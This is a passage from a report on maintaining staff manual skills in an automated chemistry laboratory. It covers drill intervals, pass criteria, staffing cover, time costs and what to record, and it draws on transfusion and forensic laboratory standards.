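| After a failure | no hazardous shifts until two passes on different days | a colleague checks all manual dilutions until the next pass | a second person approves results until four more cases in a row are right |

The chemist rehearses the safe stop on the spare vessel, which is filled with water, while the observer sends warm water through the jacket to raise the temperature. The chemist has to respond to a real thermometer, but the rig cannot reproduce foaming, fumes or the fear they might feel in an actual failure.

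Before starting, the technician finds the faulty pipette by weighing the water it delivers. One millilitre weighs about a gram, so a reading of 0.97 grams shows that the pipette is delivering too little. If the technician skips this check, the solutions in all four flasks will be too weak.

For the suspect readings, the assessor works on copies so that no false result enters the database. The faults might include an air bubble, a drifting lamp, the wrong calibration file or two swapped vials. Half of the cases have to be sound, or people would learn to call everything faulty. Someone who guessed would reach the pass mark of ten out of twelve only 2 per cent of the time. Someone who is right nine times in ten would pass 89 per cent of the time, so about one competent person in nine would fail in a given year. With that error rate, extra checking is a suitable consequence of failing, but removing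 someone from the work would be too harsh.

The safe stop needs a stricter rule. A hazardous run can start only if both people on the shift have a current pass on the safe stop. A pass lasts for the person's practice interval plus two weeks, to allow for leave. A manager who is short of staff may be tempted to pass a doubtful attempt, so the observer ticks off each critical step on a written list and attaches the temperature record.

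### Using the scores to change the interval

Each person repeats the safe stop every month until they have passed on the first attempt six times in a row, and every two months from then on. After a failure, they repeat it every two weeks until they have passed three times in a row. They repeat the dilution series every two months, moving to every three months after three passes in a row and to every month after a failure. Anyone who makes the wrong decision on two of any four suspect readings is given suspect-reading cases every month.

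Six passes in a row are good evidence of skill but not proof. A chemist who succeeds 95 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance of achieving this, but one who succeeds only 80 per cent of the time still has a 26 per cent chance. For this reason, the interval does not go beyond two months.

The laboratory can also test whether two months between practice sessions is too long. It could choose half of the people who qualify for the longer interval at random and keep them on monthly practice. With twelve staff, the comparison would reveal only a large difference, but it takes little effort, and several laboratories could combine their results.

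### Practice rules that laboratories already have

Some automated laboratories, including the hospital transfusion laboratories that match donated blood to patients, already have a minimum amount of practice for staff. Under UKTLC's *Minimum standards for staff qualifications, training, competency* (2023), agreed by British professional bodies and regulators, scientists who work across several departments should spend at least ten practical working days a year in the transfusion laboratory. The same minimum applies to senior staff who still do routine bench tasks.

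However, the standards also call for fully automatic analysers that run day and night, so someone could spend all ten days loading an analyser. Their rule on computer failures comes closer to requiring manual practice. Each laboratory must have a contingency plan and include it in staff training and competency assessments, which must also cover high-pressure situations. ANZSBT's *Guidelines for Transfusion and Immunohaematology Laboratory Practice* (2025), which apply in Australia and New Zealand, recommend that contingency plans include manual systems for a loss of automation.

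The FBI's (2025) standards for laboratories that build DNA databases require each analyst and technician to take external proficiency tests twice a year, whereas the clinical schemes mostly test the laboratory as a whole. Anyone who has needed retraining must pass a practical test before returning to the work. The robots must also pass checks once a year and after every repair.

Published accounts of automated research laboratories focus more on learning to automate than on maintaining manual skills. ALBERT, a doctoral training centre at the University of York, places robotics students in working chemistry laboratories so that they understand day-to-day experiments, according to Scientific Computing World's *ALBERT paves the way for automation in chemistry*. The article mentions no required amount of manual practice for experienced staff. AC Training Lab's *AC Dev Lab* lists teaching exercises,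 such as an automated titration of baking soda with citric acid, which train people to run the equipment rather than do its work by hand. Individual laboratories may well have unpublished internal rules on manual practice.

The transfusion rule is the most useful of these to copy, except that the invented laboratory counts completed manual tasks instead of days.

### Fitting practice into useful work

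Managers are less likely to cut practice that also produces something they need, but each kind of useful work leaves part of the skill unpractised.

| Useful work | What it practises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing control samples by hand | pipetting, labelling, judging results | time pressure, emergencies |
| Running a batch by hand during maintenance | the whole procedure with real chemistry | surprise, taking over halfway |
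| Rotating between supervising and bench work | everyday handling, knowing what normal looks like | rare faults, the quench |
| Teaching newcomers | recalling steps, explaining the reasons for them | acting alone and at speed |

Control samples are the best fit for manual practice. Canty and colleagues note that any self-driving laboratory needs routine testing and quality control, as well as control experiments for new materials, so part of this work has to happen anyway. If six people each make six series a year, they produce 36, or about one every ten days. The robot prepares the same series, and the analyser measures both. The chemist sees the robot's results only after finishing their own series.

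If the two series disagree, either could be wrong, and weighing a few transfers from each should show which. If they agree, the analyser could still be misreading both. The laboratory can catch this by including a reference sample from an outside supplier.

After a real outage, the robot should also be used to check results that staff obtained by hand. Mistry, Poles and colleagues (2019), in *Human errors in manual techniques for ABO/D grouping*, reviewed errors in determining patients' blood groups and advised confirming manual results by automation as soon as possible. A chemist who prepares dilutions by hand during a breakdown should therefore keep some of each so that the robot can repeat the measurement later.

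Planned maintenance gives staff little practice. If the synthesis line is down for two days a quarter and two people work by hand each day, twelve people share 16 turns a year. Most would get one, which is far too few for the safe stop. These days are more valuable for checking whether the written procedure still works, because the robot's version may have changed several times since anyone last did it by hand. The laboratory should use cheap batches with well-understood chemistry.

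Rotating staff between manual and automated methods is common advice. Gaulin recommends it in *AI in Laboratories*, along with manual spot-checks, but offers no data on how well this works. Rotation probably helps with ordinary handling. However, a month at the bench followed by five months of supervising would still leave a gap twice as long as the accuracy equation allows, so short, frequent turns at the bench should work better than long ones.

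Teaching makes an experienced chemist recall and explain each step, but it can also spread that chemist's shortcuts. A second person should occasionally watch the lesson and check it against the written procedure.

### Newcomers and people who never learned

The laboratory first finds out who has ever passed a check on each task and gives everybody else full training. A newcomer practises the safe stop five times in the first two weeks, weekly for the next month and monthly after that. In the resuscitation trial by Oermann and colleagues, beginners improved faster when their first sessions were close together. The newcomer counts towards safe cover only after passing on the first attempt on three different days.

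During those first two months, a newcomer works about 37 shifts as a third person alongside two qualified colleagues. Two newcomers a year would use about 74 of the 450 spare shifts. Under the UKTLC standards, a transfusion laboratory's training plan should include a point at which managers escalate the risk, such as when trainees outnumber qualified staff. The invented laboratory is stricter, allowing only one newcomer per shift, because someone correcting two beginners cannot also watch the vessel.

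Newcomers also need training on the automation. *Driving school for self-driving labs* reports that researchers rarely receive training in the particular challenges of operating such laboratories. Frugal twins, the cheap stand-ins described earlier, are useful for this. Lo, Baird and colleagues (2024), in *Review of low-cost self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials science*, give the example of a simple system that mixes colours. An instructor can also break such a system on purpose so that newcomers can practise diagnosing faults.

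### Single experts, nights and leave

In the article about ALBERT, co-director Ian Fairlamb describes a senior technician in his research group as "a single point of failure, just like the equipment is." Someone who works 220 eight-hour shifts a year is present for 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 20 per cent. If a robot is equally likely to fail at any hour, its only expert will be absent for four out of five failures.

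Keeping one qualified person on duty at all hours takes at least five people, and keeping two takes at least ten, before allowing for sickness. All twelve staff therefore learn the safe stop. Six people are enough for the other two tasks because a dilution or a suspect reading can usually wait until morning. If only one person can do a task now, that person should train two others next. The expert should then stop doing the task for a while, or colleagues will keep handing it back and get no practice.

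The laboratory can also reduce the cover it needs by starting hazardous additions only on weekday mornings, provided each finishes by mid-afternoon. It would then need two qualified people for about 260 day shifts a year, or 520 person-shifts instead of 2,190. The synthesis line would produce less, but this may be the cheapest safety measure in the plan.

Tuckley, Swarbrick and colleagues (2026), in *Laboratory Errors*, describe a transfusion laboratory scientist who misread an antibody test overnight. A second check in the morning missed the mistake, which a third scientist noticed while completing a further test. The investigators listed lone working, night work, fatigue and gaps in knowledge among the causes. In the invented laboratory, the person who checks a suspect reading therefore looks at the raw data before hearing the first person's conclusion. This should make it harder to repeat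 the mistake, though it won't help if neither person knows what the fault looks like.

Tuckley and colleagues analysed reports of 535 laboratory errors, of which 149 (27.9 per cent) mentioned too much work for the staff available, up from 18.6 per cent a year earlier. This does not prove that understaffing caused the errors, because nobody knows how often ordinary shifts are just as busy. It is still a reason to avoid a schedule that works only when nobody is absent.

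In another of their cases, staff did not tell the next shift that a blood delivery was urgent. The handover sheet listed the delivery but not its urgency, and the patient died after a long delay. A handover sheet for the synthesis line should therefore list which vessels contain unreacted material, how soon each could become dangerous, and who on the next shift has a current pass.

The UKTLC standards call for access to specialist advice at all times, for example through an on-call rota. Such a rota would work well for a suspect reading but would be too slow for the first six minutes of a safe stop.

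### The hours

| Activity in a year | People with all three tasks | People with the safe stop only |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop, 12 sessions of 20 minutes | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Observing a colleague's safe stop | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Dilution series, 6 sessions of 90 minutes | 9 hours | – |
| Observing a colleague's dilutions, twice | 3 hours | – |
| Suspect readings, 6 sessions of an hour | 6 hours | – |
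| One half-day drill for the whole laboratory | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| **Total per person** | **30 hours** | **12 hours** |

With six people in each group, the total is 252 hours. Preparing the suspect readings brings it to about 276 hours, just under 8 per cent of the laboratory's spare time. Even the busier group spends less than 2 per cent of its working hours on the scheme, and some of the dilution work replaces quality control that staff would have done anyway.

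Failures and newcomers add to this time. If one in five of the 144 safe-stop attempts fails, and each failure requires two more sessions with an observer, the repeats add about 38 hours. UKTLC's standards say that laboratories must protect time for training and assessment and include it in the staffing plan. The invented laboratory should do the same, because otherwise practice will be the first activity dropped in a busy month.

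The safe stop alone takes 96 hours of practice a year, which costs £5,760 at the £60 an hour in the earlier example. That example put the benefit of practising a quench at £7,500 a year, so monthly practice would still pay for itself there, but not by much. A laboratory with milder chemistry could reasonably practise less often.

### What to record in the first year

The laboratory tests everyone once before the scheme starts, without warning or coaching. For every later attempt, it records the date, the time since the person last practised, the steps missed, the minutes taken and any help given. It keeps the results of the first attempt separate from those of the coached ones.

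Suppose five of the twelve pass the safe stop at the start, and the same five plus six others pass a year later. If each of those six changes were equally likely to be for better or worse, all six would go the same way only about 3 per cent of the time. Fewer than six changes would be hard to distinguish from luck, so the time taken and the number of steps missed are also worth recording, because they can show smaller improvements.

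Some of any improvement will come from getting used to the test, so the final check should include a fault that nobody has practised. If staff handle the practised fault, a stopped circulator, well but don't know what to do when a temperature probe fails, they have learned only that exercise, and the laboratory needs more varied ones.

A year without an accident would be almost no evidence that staff can take over when the automation fails. If the laboratory needs an emergency quench once every two years on average, it has a 61 per cent chance of needing none in a given year, whether or not its staff can perform one well. Minor stoppages are more informative because they happen more often. For each one, staff should log when the alarm went off, when someone responded and when the process was stable.

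The laboratory should also count cancelled practice sessions and hazardous runs that started without two qualified people. If sessions take place but scores stay low, the practice needs changing or the interval between sessions is too long. If more than about one session in ten is cancelled, the laboratory has a staffing problem, and it can't yet judge from the scores whether the schedule works.
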